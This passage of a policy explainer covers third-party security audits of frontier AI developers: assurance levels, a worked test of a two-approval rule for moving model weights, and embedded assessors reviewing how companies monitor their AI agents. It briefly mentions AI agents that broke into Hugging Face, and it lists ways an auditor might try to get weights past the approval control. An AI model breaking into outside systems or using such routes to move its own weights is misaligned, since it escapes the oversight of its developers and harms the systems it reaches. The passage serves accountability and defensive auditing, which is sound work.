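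In mid-November the task force reportedly softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, describes advice that federal agencies limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. If the account is right, "voluntarily" is hard to reconcile with "not optional". The change would still address a real problem, because a candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, as Hoefer points out. Limits on federal regulators would not stop private lawsuits.

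### What an audit adds to a self-assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such audits. It defines an audit as rigorous checking by a third party that has "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor uses that access to verify the company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover four areas of risk, one of which is theft of models and user data.

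Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace outside audits, because many details should stay secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. The argument does not depend on those interests, since companies already let financial auditors see confidential accounts for the same reason.

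The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
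- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would require auditors to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's, which grade a developer's defences. Assurance levels grade the evidence about those defences, so a claim to SL4 based on an AAL-1 audit would deserve less trust than a claim to SL2 checked at AAL-2. The White House accord doesn't set an assurance level, so a company that wanted the cheapest audit would probably choose AAL-1.

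### Testing one claim

Suppose a developer says that model weights cannot leave its cluster, the group of linked computers that stores and runs them, without two approvals. An auditor could test this claim in five steps.

| Step | What the auditor does | What this can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Asks the developer to define each term | What the claim covers | Whether it is true |
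| Document review | Reads the policy, the system's design and the list of approvers | That a rule exists and the design could enforce it | Whether engineers built the system that way |
| Interviews | Asks engineers separately how they last moved weights | Workarounds and emergency exceptions | Exceptions that nobody knows about or admits |
| Records | Compares transfers with approvals | Whether recorded transfers followed the rule | Transfers outside the records |
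| Live test | Tries to move a dummy file with one approval or none | Whether the system blocks the routes tried | Other routes, and later changes |

The definitions matter. "Cannot" means software blocks the transfer, while "may not" would mean only that the company forbids it. The developer might also apply the rule to finished models but not to the copies it saves during training, which can be nearly as valuable.

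Checking a sample of records may not be enough. Suppose staff moved weights 400 times in a year, and four of those transfers lacked a second approval. An auditor who checks 60 transfers at random will miss all four with a probability of

(340 × 339 × 338 × 337) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 52%

A simple program can compare all 400 transfers with the approvals, so the auditor has little reason to sample. A transfer that left no record in the approval system is harder to find. The auditor can look for one by checking a separate source, such as the network's own count of outgoing data. If the approved transfers add up to 40 terabytes and the network sent 43, the other three need an explanation.

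For the live test, the auditor can use a file of random numbers with the same size and label as the real weights, so that nothing valuable leaks if the control fails. The auditor then tries to move the file with only one approval, with two approvals from one person using two accounts, with an administrator's login, and in many small pieces. Sending the approvers an absurd request is also useful, because a system can reliably require two approvals while both approvers approve everything.

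One successful attempt would disprove the claim as worded. If every attempt fails, the auditor can conclude only that the system blocked those routes that day. Two dishonest approvers could also steal the weights, and the claim would still be true.

An audit that ended after the interviews would still depend mostly on the developer's word. The records and the live test reduce that dependence, provided the auditor chooses what to examine. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. In this case, the finding might lapse if the developer replaced its approval software or moved the weights to a new data centre.

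### Assessors inside the company

A visiting auditor sees a company for only a few days, when it may behave better than usual. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent assessors work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have some form of on-site inspection. Four of the paper's eight authors also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

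Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not unwelcome findings, and the assessor would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. Visits could be unannounced, which would help in checking the two-approval claim. For example, an assessor who sits near the engineers might notice that one approver leaves a colleague logged in to their account at lunch, which could let one person give both approvals.

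Two assessments of this kind have taken place.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One person from METR | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site |
| Subject | Systems that monitor AI agents inside the company | Behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face |
| Result or limit | Found several unknown vulnerabilities | Could not query the model involved or directly reach infrastructure data |

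The Anthropic review is good evidence that outsiders with access find faults that a company has missed. The OpenAI review covered so much material that the assessors had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither review examined who could copy model weights. OpenAI has said that it has an independent security audit at least once a year, but it has not published the results. No developer appears to have published a completed outside review of how well it protects its weights.

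Both chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues would start with three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would add the protection of model weights later. Assessing the agents' permissions would partly cover this, because an AI agent that can read the stored weights poses much the same risk as an employee who can.

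### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Giving auditors logins increases the number of outsiders with access to a developer's systems. Mythos Preview reportedly leaked through a contractor's credentials, and audit firms are also contractors, so their credentials could create the same risk.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, and Google supported the project. Their framework rates the severity of seven kinds of security risk for each of six types of access, which range from querying a model to examining its internals or the computers that run it. The risks include model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access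 that continues after it should have ended.

The remedies follow familiar security principles. Evaluators get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and both sides plan as if someone will break in. Hurel and colleagues assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, which matters because a developer's strict rules achieve little if the evaluator stores its notes on an unprotected laptop.

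The framework covers evaluators who test models, so it does not fit a security audit exactly. An auditor can check the two-approval claim with the dummy file, the transfer records and a test account, without access to the weights. The sensitive material in such an audit is the description of the defences and their gaps.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site makes this material safer, since the developer can supervise the assessors, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take out of the building. But the assessors will also see and overhear more than they need. Vetting them and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor would reduce that risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could summarise records too sensitive to share. METR had trouble with unreliable AI agents at OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, particularly if the developer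 supplies the tool.

### Payment, expertise and standards

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one known to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Companies could, for instance, pay into a common fund that an outside body uses to appoint them.

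They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The accord does not provide for such a body, though one would probably help more than disclosure alone, because a customer who learns that an auditor depends on one client still can't tell whether the audit was any good.

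Auditors with the right expertise will be scarce at first, because all six companies gave themselves the same four weeks to hire them. The shortage should be milder than under CMMC, but many of the people with the right skills already work for the developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit firms form consortia and that a new programme accredit specialists in each field. Accrediting by field would suit weight security, because ordinary penetration testers can already test much of the two-approval claim without AI expertise.

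The lack of an agreed standard is the weakness that companies could most easily exploit. If each company writes its own minimum, an auditor could end up confirming only that it meets a low bar. The Illinois audit law has the same weakness. Emergent reports that the task force and the signatories are developing shared standards, but these have no published date. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and want auditors to choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's. This makes an audit harder to game, but also harder to compare with audits of other companies.

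However, an auditor can verify a specific claim without a common standard. Whether the two-approval claim is true does not depend on what other companies do. If the company made a claim that precise, an auditor hired in December could test it before the standards due in January are finished.
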